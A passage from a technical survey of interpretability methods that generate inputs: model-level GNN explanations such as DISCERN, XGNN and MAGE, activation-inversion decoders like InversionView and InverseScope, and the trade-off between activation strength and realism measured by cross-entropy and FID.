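| DISCERN, cosine | 3.11 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 3.15 | 4.42 | 4.61 |
| DISCERN, cross-entropy | 3.16 | 3.47 | 3.76 | 3.45 | 4.54 | 4.64 |
| DISCERN, relative cross-entropy | 3.34 | 3.47 | 3.75 | 3.48 | 4.55 | 4.59 |

DISCERN clearly beats XGNN++ with the same number of GNN runs. The comparison with random completions is less fair because DISCERN had twenty times as many attempts. DISC-GSPAN has no results for the last two datasets because their nodes have few or no labels.

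The distances are also hard to interpret. The networks have 20 units per layer, so if activations were limited to between 0 and 1, as they are in DISCERN's matching scores, no distance could exceed $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$. Some distances are much larger, so the researchers must have used activations without this limit. A graph's distance then increases if it activates the rule's units more strongly than 1, even though this doesn't make it a worse example of the rule.

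### What realism costs the match

To measure how realistic a generated graph is, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues found the largest part it shares with any graph in the dataset and divided the size of that part by the size of the generated graph. A score of 1 means that the whole graph occurs somewhere in the dataset. The XGNN++ graphs scored between 0.5 and 0.7, better than random completions but worse than DISCERN.

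This measure is more independent than the realism factor because the search doesn't optimize it, but small faults lower it only slightly. If a graph has six atoms and six bonds, and everything except one impossible bond occurs in a real molecule, it scores 11/12, or 0.92.

DISC-GSPAN always scores 1, because its subgraphs come from the dataset. On the four datasets where it worked, the distance between the graphs and the rules was 9% to 12% smaller for DISCERN with cosine than for DISC-GSPAN. This is the usual trade-off between realism and activation, but the difference is small, and it is even smaller with the other two scores. On BBBP, a dataset about which molecules can enter the brain, DISCERN with relative cross-entropy did slightly worse than DISC-GSPAN (3.48 against 3.47), although the paper describes DISCERN as better than every other method on all measures.

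DISC-GSPAN also has a different goal. It searches for subgraphs that predict whether the rule is active, and its score does not reward a close match. Part of the gap may therefore come from the choice of score rather than the restriction to real subgraphs.

The printed formula multiplies the match by $\beta$, so raising $\beta$ should make the graphs less realistic, but they reportedly became more realistic. The weights must be swapped in either the formula or the experiment. This doesn't affect the distances in the table, which use a $\beta$ of 0.5, where the two versions are the same. But anyone who wants more realistic graphs would need to check the code before choosing $\beta$.

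The scores printed next to the example graphs don't match the formulas either. Two graphs found with cross-entropy have scores of 1.84 and 1.46, but neither cross-entropy nor realism can be above zero. Realism can't because both of its terms are averages of logarithms of numbers no greater than 1. With cosine, the total can't exceed $\beta$, yet two graphs have scores of 1.6 and 1.69. The program probably uses a different scale for the scores, so we can't use them to judge how close a graph comes to a perfect match.

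The same problem affects a comparison with real neighbourhoods. For each rule, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues divided DISCERN's score by the scores of nodes that activate the rule. On the mutation dataset, DISCERN's score was 1.66 times the best real score for cosine and 1.13 times for cross-entropy. They treat ratios above 1 as improvements, which is correct only if the scores are positive. With the formulas as printed, a higher ratio would often mean a worse graph.

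### Testing the graphs on real molecules

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested more directly whether the generated graphs matter for the GNN's decisions. They looked for the graphs inside real molecules, removed them, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. On the mutation dataset, removing the graphs DISCERN found with cross-entropy lowered this probability by 0.36 on average. Removing the parts chosen by GNNExplainer, a standard method for explaining individual predictions, lowered it by 0.18, although GNNExplainer removed about half of each molecule and DISCERN about a quarter.

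A molecule usually activates several rules, and the researchers used whichever rule's graph gave the best combination of results on that molecule, which favours DISCERN in the comparison. DISCERN did worse than GNNExplainer on the HIV dataset, where the probability fell by 0.03 for DISCERN and 0.04 for GNNExplainer.

They also removed the nodes that activated a rule, together with their edges, without using a generated graph. This lowered the probability by 0.58 on the mutation dataset and 0.18 on the HIV dataset. The generated graphs therefore lose much of what the rules capture, probably in part because a single graph has to represent a rule that many different neighbourhoods activate.

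Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues mention a related limitation. If a unit responds only to which atoms are present, DISCERN still has to connect them in some particular way, and the reader may mistake those connections for part of the pattern. They suggest allowing a "wild-card" label for such cases.

### Generators that explain a class

DISCERN is unusual in looking for graphs that match a pattern inside the network. Most methods that generate graphs try to maximize the GNN's output for a class. XGNN was the first of these. At each step, its generator picks a node in the current graph and connects it either to another node or to a new one. The reward for an edge is

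$$R = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) + \lambda_1 \bar{R}_{\text{completions}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the target class for the current graph and $k$ is the number of classes, so the first term is positive when $p$ is above the chance level $1/k$. The second term comes from completing the graph ten times, much as in Monte Carlo tree search, except that the generator's own network chooses the edges. The third term penalizes graphs that break fixed rules, for example by giving an atom more neighbours than its chemical valency allows. If the reward is negative, the method removes the edge it just added.

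Yuan and colleagues first tested this on a GNN that detects whether a graph contains a cycle. All the graphs generated for "cyclic" contained a cycle, and none of those for "acyclic" did. When they tested it on molecules, the graphs generated for "mutagenic" often contained carbon rings and nitro groups, which are known to cause mutations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their graphs may not be real compounds, because valency is the only chemical rule the method applies. This rule would have ruled out DISCERN's hydrogen with two bonds, but someone has to write such rules for every new kind of data.

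XGNN's results also show why one graph per class isn't enough. Many of the graphs for "non-mutagenic" contained chlorine, which suggested that the GNN associates chlorine with harmless molecules. But when the researchers started the search from a chlorine atom, they found graphs that the GNN classified as mutagenic.

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, avoided hand-written rules and went back to gradient ascent. They give every possible edge a probability and adjust these probabilities gradually, using the Gumbel-softmax to sample graphs. Their objective is

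$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\left(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\right)$$

where $\phi_c(G)$ is the GNN's raw output for class $c$, $\psi(G)$ is its internal representation of the whole graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average representation of that class's training graphs. The second term serves as the realism term. It usually takes less than a minute to generate an explanation for a class.

However, a graph can resemble the average inside the GNN and still be impossible as a molecule. Yu and Gao (2024), in *MAGE*, checked how many of the graphs generated for the mutation dataset were chemically valid:

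| Method | Average class probability | Chemically valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGNN | 0.94 | 30% |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.92 | 16% |
| MAGE | 1.00 | 100% |

GNNInterpreter often produced disconnected pieces, and XGNN had trouble closing rings. All three methods reached high class probabilities, so the GNN's confidence did not show that most of the graphs from GNNInterpreter and XGNN were invalid.

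MAGE avoids this by assembling whole fragments of real molecules, such as rings. It cuts the molecules in the dataset into fragments, finds those most relevant to each class, and trains a generator to combine them. It then chooses the arrangement with the highest class probability. Using only existing fragments is like using an image generator, and has a similar drawback. If the GNN responds to something that spans several fragments or doesn't occur in the dataset, MAGE may be unable to show it.

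Its high class probabilities are also weak evidence that the graphs reveal anything specific about the GNN. When Yu and Gao trained the generator only to reproduce real molecules, with no reward for the class, the graphs still reached average probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 for the two classes. The choice of fragments and the final selection were apparently enough to produce these probabilities.

### Generating first and selecting afterwards

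DiGNNExplainer, the method Das and Heindorf (2025) present in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, handles realism separately from the search. It trains diffusion models on the dataset and generates 1,536 graphs without using the GNN. It discards graphs that connect node types that are never connected in the data, and for each class it keeps the graph with the highest probability.

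On a small dataset of molecules that cause mutations, this took 6,910 seconds, compared with 27 for XGNN and 5 for GNNInterpreter. Almost all that time went into training the diffusion models, and scoring the graphs took less than a second. Since the graphs don't depend on the target, one could score the same collection against every activation rule with little extra computation. This would work like scanning a dataset, but with graphs small enough to read.

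The graphs are realistic in some respects. On that dataset, their clustering (how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other) matched that of the real graphs perfectly, while XGNN and GNNInterpreter were far off. Das and Heindorf conclude that their method, DiGNNExplainer, generates the most realistic graphs. But in their comparison of the graphs' spectra, which summarize a graph's overall structure, it did worse than XGNN, GNNInterpreter and another diffusion method, D4Explainer, on all seven datasets.

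DiGNNExplainer also reached a class probability of 0.999 on a network of researchers and their publications, compared with 0.561 for the best of the older methods. Most of this advantage comes from the methods explaining different GNNs. The older methods can't generate details such as a researcher's keywords, so they had to explain a GNN trained without them. DiGNNExplainer reached 0.641 on a GNN of that kind.

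Das and Heindorf warn that a high class probability can come from a graph that would never occur in practice. For example, in one of their comparisons on a film dataset, a simpler generator achieved a class probability of 0.999, but its graphs contained only 36% of the typical groups of connected nodes found in the real data, compared with about 90% for DiGNNExplainer's graphs.

Other recent methods also combine generation and selection. *GIN-Graph* (2025) trains a generator to produce graphs that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, and accepts only those that pass a validity threshold. *GCFX* (2026) generates counterfactuals, which are altered graphs that the GNN classifies differently, and selects a small, varied set that covers as many of the original graphs as possible. Seeing a set of examples rather than a single graph makes a reader less likely to assume that a class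 has only one typical pattern.

### Starting from a real graph

For activation rules, some of the researchers behind DISCERN soon tried the opposite approach. Kamal, Vincent and colleagues, in *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, start from a real graph that activates the rule and remove whatever the rule doesn't need:

1. Collect all the real graphs that activate the rule.
2. Find the median graph, the one with the smallest average distance to the others.
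3. Try removing each node in turn, and keep the version whose activations have the highest cosine with the rule.
4. Repeat step 3 until no removal improves the cosine.

The distance between two graphs measures how poorly their nodes match, based on whether the matched nodes have the same type and are equally far from the other nodes. Computing this distance for every pair is slow, so the method can estimate the median graph from a varied sample. For one mutation rule with 3,490 graphs, using about 35% of them saved almost 60% of the time. The estimated median lacked a nitrogen atom that the true median contained, so sampling can change what a reader concludes about the rule.

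For one rule on the HIV dataset, removing nodes raised the cosine from 0.48 to 0.65 and left a ring of five atoms. The result is always part of a real molecule, so it can't contain a hydrogen with two bonds unless the data do. But removing one node at a time can get stuck, like swapping one token at a time, and the search can only reach parts of one molecule. Kamal and colleagues don't compare the final cosines with DISCERN's, so we can't tell how much lower they are with this approach. They suggest starting Monte Carlo tree search from the median graph, which would let the search add nodes as well.

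They also used tree search to find the rules themselves. On the mutation dataset, exhaustive search took 69 hours and Monte Carlo tree search took 35, while beam search took less than 20 minutes on every dataset. The faster methods generally found less informative rules, but for one class and layer of BA2, the first two rules from Monte Carlo tree search scored 674 and 433, compared with 700 and 261 from exhaustive search. Each new rule changes the scores of the remaining ones, so taking the best rule first doesn't always give the best set.

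*ActiMine-GNN* (Raj and Mileo, February 2026) uses a fast algorithm for frequent combinations to find sets of units that are often active together. A decision tree with at most four levels then turns these sets into rules for predicting the class. For a given graph, the method highlights the nodes that activate the relevant rule. On the three datasets tested, the highlighted nodes made up 15% to 18% of a graph, and the GNN assigned them to the same class as the whole graph in 88% to 94% of the cases where a rule applied.

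These percentages aren't comparable with DISCERN's results, because Raj and Mileo count unchanged predictions, while Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues measure changes in probability. ActiMine-GNN also doesn't produce an example graph for each rule, though Raj and Mileo mention that future work could use models to generate one. *LogicXGNN* (2025) similarly turns activations into on/off states and links the resulting logical rules to subgraphs of the input.

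All these methods analyze either each layer separately or only the last one, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that rules in different layers may describe the same thing. *MINAR* (2026) instead traces circuits, which are sets of individual neurons and the connections between them. A circuit could show which earlier-layer units a rule depends on, and a search could then look for a graph that activates them all.

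## Models trained to turn activations back into inputs

The searches described so far look for an input that activates a target pattern as strongly as possible. Activation inversion instead takes the activations that a network computed for one input and looks for other inputs that produce nearly the same activations. The activations encode only what these inputs have in common. For example, suppose that a layer's activations barely change when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", but change a lot when the sentence is about someone else. These activations encode that the subject is John, but little about what he has or does.

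There are too many possible inputs to test, so researchers train a generator, often called a decoder, to produce text or images from activations. Training takes time, but the decoder can then handle new activations without a new search.

### How close is close enough?

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the set of matching inputs as

$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{\, x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

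Here $z$ is the given vector of activations, and $f(x)$ is the vector that the network computes at the same place for input $x$, so it is no longer a single number. $D$ is a distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. In most of their experiments, the distance was

$$D(f(x), z) = \frac{\|f(x) - z\|}{\|z\|}$$

and the threshold was 0.1, so a vector could differ from $z$ by up to 10% of $z$'s length. A text has a vector for every token, and the closest one counts.

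Suppose a network's vector for a string of letters consists of the number of a's and 0.01 times the number of b's. For "aab", the vector is (2, 0.01). Adding another "b" gives (2, 0.02), at a distance of 0.005. Adding another "a" gives (3, 0.01), at a distance of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, "aabb" is in the set and "aaab" isn't, so we would conclude that the vector encodes the number of a's and hardly encodes the number of b's.

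With a threshold of zero, the set would contain only strings with exactly the same letters. For a real language model, it would contain only the original text, because Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these models give different texts different activations. An exact match therefore doesn't show which of the text's properties matter.

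A very small threshold can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues studied a small network that adds three-digit numbers. The inputs whose activations at the plus sign most closely matched those for "982+347" all had first numbers beginning with 98, which suggests that the activations encode those digits. But the activations at the plus sign differed by at most 0.0184 between any two inputs, and replacing them with their average had almost no effect on the network's answers, so the network hardly used this information.

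Larger thresholds give coarser descriptions. For one part of the same network, at the smallest threshold, the first number began with 5 and the second with 7. At a larger threshold, the two digits could swap places, and at a still larger one, the only requirement was that one of the numbers began with 5. Huang and colleagues argue that such descriptions agree and differ only in detail. They choose the threshold after looking at the samples, so the choice is partly a judgement about which differences the rest of the network can detect.

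### InversionView on a network that counts letters

InversionView works as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs, and store the activations together with the inputs.
2. Train a decoder to predict each input, token by token, from its activations.
3. Give the decoder the activations of interest and sample many inputs.
4. Run the network on each sample, and keep those within the threshold.

The decoder is trained to recover the original input, but the researcher also wants other inputs that activate the chosen pattern. Step 3 therefore adds noise to the activations and makes the decoder more likely to choose less probable tokens.

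One of the networks in the paper reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how often the letter after the bar occurs before it (here, 8 times). It has two layers and is right 99.5% of the time. For an input with three g's, the samples within the threshold showed how the network arrives at its answer:

| Where the activations come from | Letter in the samples | Count in the samples |
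| --- | --- | --- |
| The "g" after the bar, halfway through layer 1 | always g | 3 or 4 |
| The same "g", at the end of layer 1 | always g | always 3 |
| The colon, in layer 2 | g, c, m and others | always 3 |

The first layer counts the g's, at first only roughly. The second layer copies the count to the colon and drops most of the information about which letter was counted, which the answer doesn't need. Searching for the strongest activation would not show this directly, because it reveals what raises an activation, not what leaves it unchanged.

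To test this account, Huang and colleagues replaced activations with those from an input that differed by one letter. Doing so along the path they had identified changed the network's prediction as expected. The samples showed that the adding network doesn't reliably carry from the ones to the hundreds, which explained all its mistakes. InversionView's results also matched those of an earlier, much more laborious analysis of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on all but 3 of 26 components.

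### InverseScope and larger models

InversionView's decoder treats the activations as an extra token, so they compete with the text for the decoder's attention. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, give them a separate route. In each layer, the generator updates its own internal state $h$ for the text so far:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \tanh(q \cdot k)\, v$$

The vector $q$ comes from $h$, while $k$ and $v$ come from the activations being inverted. The vector $v$ determines what information they contribute, and the factor $\tanh(q \cdot k)$, which is between −1 and 1, determines how much of it the generator uses at this point in the text. (A third design, in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), converts the activations into several artificial tokens.)

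Luo and colleagues first fine-tune a small language model on the relevant kind of text, then freeze it and train only the additional layers. They add noise to the activations during training because without it the generator tended to memorize which text belonged to which activations.

They compared the two methods on the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the components that move information between tokens. The inputs were sentences such as "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". On average, 10.2% of InversionView's samples fell outside the threshold, compared with 3.5% of InverseScope's. For each method's worst head, the figures were 60.5% and 31.7%. For the same number of attempts, InverseScope therefore gives about 7% more usable samples on average and about 73% more in the worst case. Some of the gain may not come from the new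 layers, because InversionView adds noise when sampling, which can push samples outside the threshold.

Luo and colleagues summarize the samples by measuring how often they keep a given property of the original. Samples for one head kept "Mary" as the giver, and samples for another kept "John" as the recipient. A third head seemed to encode the gift, since all nine samples within a distance of 0.1 contained "drink". But "drink" also appeared in 7 of the 10 samples shown for the first head and 5 of the 10 for the second. Such rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the generator would produce the same word from unrelated activations.

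The method also helped to explain why copying activations from a translation prompt into another prompt has different effects at different layers. If the first prompt contains examples of English words with their French translations, copying from some middle layers makes the model translate the second prompt's word into French. Copying from later layers makes it output the translation of the first prompt's word instead. In Gemma 2 2B, the method's samples had the same pair of languages as the original prompt from about layer 13, but the same word to be translated only from about layer 16. Between these layers, the activations apparently contain information about the task but not yet about the word.

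The 2025 version of *InverseScope* worked on models of up to 7 billion parameters and was reliable only for texts of a few dozen tokens. The July 2026 version extends the method to models of up to 14 billion parameters and reports that it generalizes to inputs unlike those used in training. The earlier generators had each learned one narrow kind of text, often built from templates. The new version also reports analogies between the activations of whole sentences, similar to the arithmetic with word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

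### FeatInv: from feature maps to images

An image classifier computes a vector for each of many positions in an image, and these vectors form a feature map. ResNet50's last feature map has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers each. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) trains a diffusion model to generate images from these maps. Diffusion guidance for single neurons needs no training, but it raises one neuron's activation instead of matching a whole feature map.

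FeatInv starts with a small version of Stable Diffusion and keeps its weights fixed. A trainable copy of some of the model's parts takes the feature map as input and adds its output to that of the original parts. These additions are zero at first, so training begins with a model that already generates realistic images.

Neukirch and colleagues tested three classifiers with 10,000 images each. They also trained versions that received only the average over all positions. The cosine similarity in the table is between the original feature map and the generated image's map.

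| Classifier | Generator receives | Cosine similarity | Same top class | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | full map | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
| ResNet50 | average | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | full map | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| ConvNeXt | average | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | full map | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| SwinV2 | average | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

The full map is clearly better on every measure, so the positions matter. The class matches are less impressive than they look, because the three classifiers recognised 68%, 71% and 72% of the images that the diffusion model made from the class name alone. For ResNet50, that was a higher share than with the feature map.

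FeatInv's images match only moderately on cosine similarity, which is a stricter test. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of at least 0.9 for GPT-2 small (a cosine distance of at most 0.1). The numbers aren't fully comparable across networks, but FeatInv has no such threshold, so its images show only roughly what a feature map encodes.

FeatInv can also show what part of a feature map represents. The researchers split ConvNeXt's maps for the indigo bunting, a blue bird, into three components. They reduced one component at a time to a quarter of its strength, then generated images from the original and altered maps with the same random seeds. Depending on the component, the images differed mainly in the sky, the bird's head and breast, or the branches and leaves. Reducing a component worked better than increasing it, perhaps because larger values were outside the range the generator had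 seen in training.

Each classifier and layer needs its own FeatInv model, which takes 45 to 60 hours to train on two GPUs. InversionView and InverseScope can use one generator for many places in a network. Even so, training is most worthwhile for studying many activations of the same network.

### Text for any direction

The text decoders described so far learn from activations that the network computed for real inputs. The direction of an SAE latent isn't such an activation, so these decoders may handle it poorly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a generator that accepts both activations and SAE directions. They first trained it on 8 million examples, half of them activations with their texts and half SAE directions with dataset examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the generator wrote eight texts for each direction and the model under study (Qwen3.6-27B, an open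 language model) processed them. Training reinforced the texts whose activations had the highest cosine similarity with the direction.

They tested the generator on 486 activation vectors from web text it had not seen. The best of eight generated texts had an average cosine of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best passage from 10 million tokens of real text. If each doubling of the real text kept adding 0.025, it would take about a thousand times as much text to reach 0.82. EPO and GCG reached only about 0.4 on 64 of the vectors, and took 280 and 82 times as much computing time per target as generating 64 texts. These ratios exclude the computing time used to train the generator.

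The texts were also fluent, and slightly more predictable to another language model than the original passages. The generator's reinforcement learning included no reward for fluency, so the fluency must come from the underlying language model and the first stage of training. The researchers have not tested how much further they could push the cosine before the text gets worse. In a separate test, they used short passages about a concept that the passages never name. One mentioned a telegram, a ration book and a man's missing photograph, but not war. From the activations at the end of that passage, the generator wrote about someone who "didn't come back" from the war.

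Reinforcement learning makes inversion somewhat less informative because it rewards the generator for finding the closest match, not for covering the whole set of matching inputs. By a standard measure of diversity, eight generated texts for an SAE latent were equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts on average, compared with 2.9 for eight dataset passages. If all the generated texts are about the same thing, the direction may be specific, or the generator may be producing repetitive texts.

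### Inputs the decoder never proposes

The realism of all these examples comes from training data. Running the network on each sample shows how closely that sample matches the target activation, but not which matching inputs are missing. If the decoder for the counting network had only produced strings about the letter "g", every sample could have passed this check, and the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the colon encodes the letter.

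Huang and colleagues could test this directly on the adding network because it has only 810,000 possible inputs. For eight activation vectors, they computed how likely the decoder was to produce each input. No matching input had an unusually low probability for its distance, though the decoder rarely produced some inputs near the threshold until the researchers added noise or made less probable tokens more likely.

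Nobody can list all possible sentences, so for natural text they recommend writing counterexamples. If the samples suggest that a vector encodes "the subject is John", the researcher writes sentences about other people and checks that their activations fall outside the threshold. In their experiments, these activations always did. This tests a specific hypothesis well, but it covers only the alternatives that the researcher thinks of.

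The problem is more serious for unfamiliar inputs. When Neukirch and colleagues gave FeatInv the feature maps of artistic images, it reproduced the images' content well but their style less well. ConvNeXt may not represent style, or FeatInv, which was trained on ImageNet, may be unable to generate it. If the feature maps of the original and the reconstruction were very similar, that would favour the first explanation, because ConvNeXt would hardly be distinguishing the two styles.

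The generator that De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained also failed on some SAE latents. It did not activate 6.5% of 512 latents in any of 64 attempts. It failed more often on rare latents and on those related to position. For example, it failed on 29% of the latents for lists and tables but only 0.1% of those for topics. A language model that was shown dataset examples could write realistic text that activates the missing latents, so such text does exist. The researchers suspect that a direction alone sometimes doesn't contain enough information about the context in which its latent activates. If so, other generators that receive only the direction would have the same difficulty.

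## What realism costs and whether it helps people understand

Most methods for generating inputs give up some activation to make the inputs more realistic. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how one measures realism and whether realistic inputs help people work out what the target pattern detects.

### Measures of realism

The usual measure of realism for text is cross-entropy under a language model. Its best-known weakness is that repetitive text scores well, because a language model predicts a word more confidently the more often it has just appeared. Suppose a prompt repeats one word 12 times, with a cross-entropy of 9 for the first token, 5 for the second, 2 for the third and 0.2 for each of the rest. The mean is about 1.5, which would be excellent for ordinary prose.

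ContextBench rejects such prompts, since it accepts only those with a mean cross-entropy between 3 and 9. But high and low values can average out to an acceptable mean even when no part of the prompt is fluent. For example, six random tokens with a cross-entropy of 10 each, followed by six repetitions at 0.5 each, average 5.25. Graham and colleagues also mention that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on the language model used to measure it.

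Five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences from 0 to 5, with 20 sentences each from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o. The raters agreed closely with each other, and the rank correlation between low cross-entropy and their ratings was 0.94.

The correlation strongly supports using cross-entropy on text of that kind. However, the sentences were rewritten lines from short stories, not prompts for activating latents, and none came from GCG, which produces the strangest text. The stories probably contained few repeated words, so the test provides little evidence about repetitive text, where cross-entropy is most likely to fail. Differences between the methods may also account for part of the correlation. If GPT-4o writes both the most predictable sentences and the best ones, the correlation over all 80 will be high even if cross-entropy is unrelated to quality among the EPO sentences.

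For images, the standard measure is FID, which has this formula:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average activations for the real and generated images, $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are their covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single activation, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

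FID therefore compares only averages and spread. Suppose an activation is 0 for half of all photographs and 10 for the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 5. Generated images whose activations form a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would get a perfect FID of zero, even though many of them have activations near 5, which no photograph has.

The result also depends on which network supplies the activations. *VITAL* generated images for the classifier DenseNet121 and computed FID twice. DeepInversion did better than VITAL with DenseNet121's own activations (0.20 against 0.27), but worse with ResNet50's (93 against 79). The difference in scale between the two tests doesn't matter. CLIP recognised 59% of VITAL's images and only 10% of DeepInversion's, which suggests that the ranking from ResNet50's activations was more sensible.

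A lower FID doesn't always mean more recognisable images. When VITAL used 5 reference images per class instead of 50, its FID for ResNet50 improved from 59 to 40, but the share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 58%. Averaging over fewer references probably made the images more varied, which brought their spread closer to that of real photographs without making individual images easier to recognise.

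For graphs, DISCERN measures how much of a generated graph also occurs in a real one. This measure penalises a single impossible bond only lightly, and it favours very small graphs. Two bonded carbon atoms, for example, would get a perfect score because they occur in almost every organic molecule, but a chemist would learn nothing from them.

Human ratings depend on what the raters see. In a study for *VITAL*, 58 people first rated from 1 to 5 how well images matched a given word. Someone who has just read "zebra" will readily accept some stripes as a zebra, and the paper acknowledges this bias. The participants then rated how well images for neurons inside the network matched real image patches that activate those neurons. VITAL makes its images by matching patches of this kind, so it has an advantage over MACO on this second task, whether or not the content its images share with the patches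 affects the neuron.

The last part avoided both problems. Participants described an image in their own words, and a text model measured how similar each description was to the class name. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. This is good evidence that people can recognise what VITAL's images show, though not that the images show what the network uses.

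### Does the best method depend on the measure?

ContextBench and the ADAPT paper both compared EPO, which rewards fluency, with GCG, which doesn't. They reached opposite results:

| | Graham and colleagues | Cardoso and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents | GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents |
| Fluency requirement | cross-entropy between 3 and 9 | none |
| Latents of Gemma 2 2B | 102, chosen by hand from layer 15 onwards | 486, sampled from six layers |
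| Activation counted | largest in the prompt | at the last position |
| Prompt length | 36 tokens | 10 for GCG, 8 to 15 for EPO |
| EPO's search | 8 prompts, 150 iterations | 6 prompts, 50 iterations |
| GCG's search | 1 prompt, 150 iterations | 6 separate prompts, 50 iterations |

EPO does better than GCG in ContextBench even when prompts need not be fluent, so the fluency requirement can't be the main reason for its success. Graham and colleagues report the average activation of all prompts, fluent or not, relative to the strongest dataset example. It was higher for EPO (3.3) than for GCG (2.2), even though EPO's results include prompts selected mainly for fluency. The fluency requirement does hurt GCG, which had no acceptable prompt for 22 of the 102 latents.

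The search budget is a more likely explanation. In ContextBench, EPO worked on eight prompts at once and GCG on one, so if each prompt produced the same number of candidates, EPO tested eight times as many. In the ADAPT paper, EPO was at a disadvantage because it spread its six prompts over fluency weights from 0.1 to 15, while GCG's result was the best of six separate searches.

A smaller experiment in ContextBench better isolates the effect of the fluency limits. EPO-Assist normally uses GPT-4o, but Graham and colleagues also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the story task. The sentences rewritten with GPT-4o shifted the prediction further towards the desired word, by an average of 2.2 compared with 1.7 for GPT-4o-mini, but they were less fluent, with an average cross-entropy of 8.5 compared with 5.4. When only sentences with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 counted, the GPT-4o-mini version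 won 60% of the time.

Requiring fluency changed the winner, even though the task and the search were the same. This result depends heavily on the upper limit of 9, because the average sentence from the GPT-4o version was already close to it. A limit of 12 might well have reversed the result. None of GCG's sentences on this task met the limits, so the comparison left GCG out.

A ranking of methods therefore means little without the fluency limits, the score used and the number of candidates tested. Plotting the highest activation each method reaches at each level of cross-entropy, with equal budgets, would be more informative and would let readers choose the level they need.

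### ADAPT's fluency experiment

Cardoso and colleagues tested two possible benefits of a fluency penalty. The first is that it might help the search by steering it away from gibberish prompts that no single swap improves.

They tested this on 50 latents from the last three of their six layers, most of them hard for GCG to activate. They measured a latent's hardness by dividing its highest activation in the dataset by the average activation GCG reached over all iterations of its six searches. For example, if the best dataset example reaches 20 and GCG averages 5, the hardness is 4. They then split the latents into five equal groups by hardness and drew 5, 8, 10, 12 and 15 latents from them, with the most from the hardest group.

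They ran GCG on these latents with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Heavier penalties lowered activations across the whole set, so the penalty didn't help the search avoid dead ends. The penalty stayed constant during each run, so, as the researchers point out, the experiment doesn't test ADAPT's rising penalty.

The second possible benefit is that fluent prompts are easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 latents. Fifty came from the first experiment, and the other ten were latents for which the search had beaten the best dataset example. For each latent, the raters saw three prompts in random order, one from plain GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT. They also saw the top dataset examples and the researchers' explanation of the latent.

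They rated each prompt on this scale:

1. The prompt has no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area but otherwise uninterpretable.
3. The pattern is understandable with the help of the explanation and examples, but not from the prompt alone.
4. The pattern is clear but differs from the examples, for instance because it is in another language.
5. The pattern is obvious and matches the examples.

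The ratings for GCG were about the same with and without the penalty. For plain GCG, prompts with higher activations relative to the dataset got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. Almost all the prompts with higher activations than the best dataset example were interpretable. ADAPT's prompts got significantly better ratings than those from either version of GCG.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that high activation matters more than fluency for interpretability. The experiment partly supports this, but there are several reasons for caution.

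The penalty may have been too weak to make much difference. All 50 of the harder latents came from later layers, where activations tend to be high. With a penalty weight of 1, increasing a prompt's cross-entropy by 5 lowers its score by only 5, which is a tenth of the activation for a latent that can reach 50. The paper doesn't report how fluent the penalized prompts were. If they were nearly as garbled as the others, we would expect similar ratings.

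The correlation also compares different latents. A latent that responds to the word "magnet" is easy to activate and easy to recognise in a prompt, while a latent for some subtle property of a text's structure may be neither. This would produce a correlation even if raising a latent's activation never made its prompts clearer. The ten latents added for their high activations probably strengthened the correlation further, since extreme cases tend to do that. One could avoid these problems by rating several prompts that activate the same latent to different degrees.

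Most importantly, the raters already had an explanation of the latent, so they were judging whether they could find a known pattern in a prompt, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. If you know that a latent is about magnets, you can spot "magnetism" among fragments of code and foreign words. Without the explanation, you would have to guess which fragments matter. Fluent text might help more in that case, because the words around the trigger would at least belong to one topic. The raters' agreement was also moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

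ADAPT also has a fluency penalty, so its good ratings aren't evidence against fluency. The ratings could come from its higher activations, from applying the penalty late, or from using a language model to suggest tokens.

### The case for fluent text

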